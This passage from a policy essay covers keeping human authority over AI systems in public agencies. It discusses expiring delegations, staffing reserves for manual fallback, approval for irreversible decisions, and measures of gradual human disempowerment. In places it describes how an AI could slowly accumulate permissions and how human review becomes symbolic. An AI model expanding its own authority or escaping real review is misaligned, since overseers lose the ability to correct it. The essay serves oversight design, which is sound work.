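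The first guardrail also requires something that nobody can yet guarantee. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham in which the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. The guardrail's promise that people can notice a failure and intervene is more realistic, but it depends on having people who are able to do both.

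Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States may be hard to persuade. Three months before Burnham's statement, a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). The Compact might avoid this objection by relying on existing institutes for its independent checks. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a summary of a Politico analysis, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and divisions inside the British government among the obstacles.

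### Delegations that expire

William MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set term unless legislators renew them. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he gives 20 years as an example and notes that Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. The term could also be measured in computation, which would make sense if AI systems came to do decades of work in a few months. A simpler version for a public agency might end an AI system's delegated authority whenever the supplier replaces the model.

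An end date can also make an agreement easier to reach. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent agreements five years later, and these took effect four years after that. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

The main danger of time-limited delegation is that renewal becomes routine. The US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. A government can also use each term to make the next one harder to refuse, as in the "lock-in escape velocity" that MacAskill (2025) describes in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. In an agency, renewal could become harder to refuse without anyone planning it, because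 the human assessors leave during the first term.

MacAskill says that nobody has vetted his suggestions deeply, and he expects many to prove misguided or even harmful. Expiry dates are among the better supported because governments have long used them, but the record shows that they work only if refusing to renew is a practical option.

### Staffing an agency that automates 95% of its decisions

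How many trained people would make refusal practical? Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 decisions a month, spread evenly. Software makes 95,000 of them and human assessors make the other 5,000. The agency wants to be able to return to manual work within a month. The estimate below rests on these invented assumptions:

- A trained assessor needs 45 minutes to decide a case without the software.
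- Each assessor has 120 hours a month for casework, enough for 160 decisions.
- Training takes six months, so new recruits cannot help in the first month.
- Staff can read the case files and the rules without the software.
- In an emergency, assessors work 25% longer and make 200 decisions a month.
- In an emergency, the agency can also let 40% of cases, all routine renewals, continue for six months without a new decision.
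- The agency keeps a reserve list of trained people who normally do other work, and 80% of them can report when called.

| | Full service | Emergency service |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions needed each month | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Decisions per assessor | 160 | 200 |
| Assessors needed at work | 625 | 300 |
| Assessors already deciding cases | 32 | 32 |
| Extra assessors needed | 593 | 268 |
| People needed on the reserve list | 742 | 335 |

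The agency therefore needs about 367 trained people to resume an emergency service, or 774 to resume a full one, far more than the 32 who handle everyday cases.

Even the emergency plan leaves a backlog, which will reach 53,600 urgent cases if nobody from the reserve starts until the end of the month. Clearing them over the next six months would take another 45 assessors. The postponed renewals would also start to fall due after six months, so the agency would have to begin training recruits immediately.

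If 8% of the agency's reserve leaves each year and nobody replaces them, 335 people become 261 after three years and 63 after 20. A 20-year delegation would therefore be far too long for this agency. Legislators would still have a real choice at the end of a three-year term, especially if the agency trained about 27 new people a year.

Records are as important as staff. The agency needs each claimant's original documents and the rules in a form that people can apply, because an assessor can do little with a file that contains only the software's scores. Its contract should require the supplier to hand over both on request. The subpostmasters' experience shows why, since they could not get logs held by Fujitsu that could have helped them.

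### Practicing without the system

An agency cannot know whether its plan works without testing it. It could have one office decide cases without the software for a week every three months, then measure how long each case took and how many decisions were wrong. If a case took 70 minutes instead of 45, the agency would learn before a national failure that the emergency service needs 467 assessors at work, not 300.

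In late November 2026, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and Enikos reported that online services were down. The Prime Minister's Office said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because of fears about cyberattacks on GPS.

Managers can easily weaken an exercise by choosing a quiet week, the best assessors and the simplest cases. They may also cancel it when the agency is busy, which is when a failure would do the most harm. An outside auditor should therefore choose the office and the date, and legislators could refuse to renew the delegation if the agency has not recently passed an exercise.

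### Separate approval for what cannot be undone

Some harms happen too quickly for these measures to help. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) proposes that AI should not be authorized to carry out decisions that would be very hard to reverse. It also proposes denying AI direct control of critical resources, such as weapons, bank accounts or large computing clusters, and limiting how fast AI can expand its own permissions without outside approval.

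Their model measures a decision-maker's control as

*λ* × *ι* × *ρ* × *φ*,

where *λ* is how many decisions it makes in a given time, *ι* is their average impact, *ρ* is how widely they take effect, and *φ* is the share that take effect without any real chance of outside reversal. Whoever has the highest total is effectively in charge. In the benefits agency, suppose impact and reach are the same for every decision and nobody reviews the assessors' 5,000. The assessors then stay in charge only if less than about 5.3% of the software's 95,000 decisions escape real review. This shows how quickly volume can outweigh a formal right to overrule, but nobody has an agreed way to measure impact or reach.

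Volume also makes rare disasters likely. If each automated decision independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of contributing to an irreversible harm, the chance of at least one such harm in a month is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^95,000 ≈ 61%.

The same formula applies to human assessors, so it is a reason to protect against irreversible decisions whoever makes them.

Shu and Wei's main theorem is that their three limits would keep people in control without any proof that AI always behaves correctly. This is attractive given the AI Security Institute's warning, but the proof has a gap. The limit on self-expansion restricts how fast an AI gains permissions, not how many it can eventually have, so it would allow an AI to gain a little authority every year indefinitely. The paper is also purely theoretical, and Shu and Wei acknowledge that researchers still need to calibrate the model with evidence from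 particular sectors.

The practical idea does not depend on the theorem. Suppose 3% of the agency's automated decisions could cause permanent harm, for instance by stopping the rent payments of a family already in arrears. That is 2,850 decisions a month, and an assessor would have to approve each one before it took effect. At 45 minutes per decision, this would take 18 assessors. They would also keep their skills, so the agency could cut its emergency reserve list from 335 people to 313.

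The hardest part is deciding which decisions belong in the 3%. If the software sorts the cases, it can misclassify a dangerous one. European law already requires human involvement in some automated decisions, but the Uber case showed how easily that involvement can become symbolic. Shu and Wei also recognize this danger. They expect organizations to weaken the limits in small, reasonable steps, first automating recommendations, then low-risk actions and eventually the handling of exceptions.

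### Independent reviewers and measures of human influence

The agency also needs reviewers who do not depend on its software, because AI models often make the same errors. If the software gets 2% of its decisions wrong, or 1,900 a month, an auditor's model that shares 40% of those errors will miss at least 760 of them. For some reviews, a person who has not seen the software's answer should therefore start from the original documents. Reviewers also need the power to demand records, because the Australian Ombudsman's review of Robodebt failed when officials misled it.

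The AI Security Institute may face a similar problem internationally. It is offering to evaluate companies' models independently, but Burnham has so far asked the companies to cooperate rather than compelling them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as delicately balancing keeping Britain in touch with AI developments in the US and China against responding to louder calls for regulation.

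Kulveit and colleagues, who developed the theory of gradual disempowerment, propose measuring whether people are losing influence across a whole society, which individual reviews would not reveal. In the economy, researchers could track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. In politics, they could track the complexity of laws and whether elections and other democratic procedures still affect what governments do. In culture, they could compare how much widely read or watched material comes from people and how much from AI.

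Nobody yet knows what level of any of these measures would be dangerous. Longer laws may mean that citizens can no longer follow them, or that legislators have closed some loopholes. Managers can also manipulate a target. An agency required to show a 5% override rate could order its reviewers to overturn a few trivial decisions each week. For the benefits agency, the most useful figure is probably how many days it took to restore manual service in the last surprise exercise, since that number is hard to improve without improving the service.

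Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors, making democratic procedures faster and more representative, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. The delegates might help a claimant match an agency's expertise, though she would then depend on another AI system. A major machine-learning conference published their wider argument in *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), but the remedies are mostly short lists. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mainly as stopgaps and acknowledge that they have no convincing picture of how a society could use highly capable AI and keep people influential.

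### Objections and replies

If an assessor costs the agency $80,000 a year, automating the 593 jobs saves about $47.4 million a year, before paying for the software. Giving 335 reserve members ten days of practice each, out of 220 working days, costs about $1.2 million, and the 18 assessors who approve irreversible decisions cost $1.4 million. Keeping authority recoverable therefore costs between 5% and 6% of the saving, which seems a reasonable price for insurance.

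However, this estimate assumes that the reserve members have other useful jobs, perhaps in appeals, audits or local offices. If all 335 did nothing but wait for an emergency, they would cost the agency $26.8 million, or 56% of the saving, and few finance ministries would pay that for long. Several agencies could cut the cost by sharing a reserve, but a cyberattack that hit them all at once would leave each with too few people.

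Delay is a smaller problem for this agency, because 97% of its automated decisions would still take effect immediately. For the other 3%, the agency could keep paying the claimant until a person had looked at the file.

Competitors may reject safeguards that slow them down. This matters little for a benefits agency, whose claimants cannot move to a faster rival, but much more for armies and AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. MacAskill notes that if the United States slowed its AI development, China could have a strong incentive to speed up and overtake it before anyone noticed.

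But MacAskill also thinks that the leaders of both countries would probably prefer to avoid explosive change that could threaten their own power. Spying would make it hard to hide a broken promise, so each side could respond to cheating. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that concerns about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, which suggests some interest. It is much less certain that the two governments could verify each other's human reviews, because inspectors can count reviewers more easily than they can find out whether those reviewers read the files.

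Emergencies give governments another reason to drop the safeguards. After a flood, for example, the agency might receive three months' claims in a week, and ministers might suspend human approval to get money out quickly. This could be the right decision, but the suspension might outlast the flood, especially if the agency sends its approvers to other jobs. An emergency suspension should therefore expire after a short period, perhaps 14 days, unless a body other than the agency renews it.

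The agency could also suspend the checks only for decisions in the claimant's favor. A wrong payment costs public money, while a wrong refusal after a flood may leave a family with nowhere to sleep. The agency would still have to correct overpayments fairly, or it could repeat the harm of Robodebt. This does not work for weapons or power grids, where either mistake is dangerous, so safeguards there need to be fast enough to use during the emergency.

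The most difficult objection is that people may take back decisions that the machine was making well. If assessors get 6% of cases wrong and the software gets 2% wrong, moving 95,000 decisions a month back to people produces 3,800 extra mistakes a month. A government might do this after one widely reported error, without comparing the two error rates. The exercises would also give some claimants a worse decision than the software would have given them.

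The agency can avoid much of the harm from exercises by having people and software decide the same cases separately. When they disagree, a second assessor can look at the original documents before a decision takes effect. This costs more, but it produces the evidence legislators need to decide whether to renew the delegation, which they can do if the software keeps doing better than people.

The power to withdraw a system could be used foolishly. Legislators could require a public comparison of error rates before a permanent withdrawal, while letting the agency pause the software immediately if something seems badly wrong. They should set a deadline for the comparison and assign it to someone outside the agency, because an agency that wanted to keep its software could otherwise delay the result until the reserve was gone.
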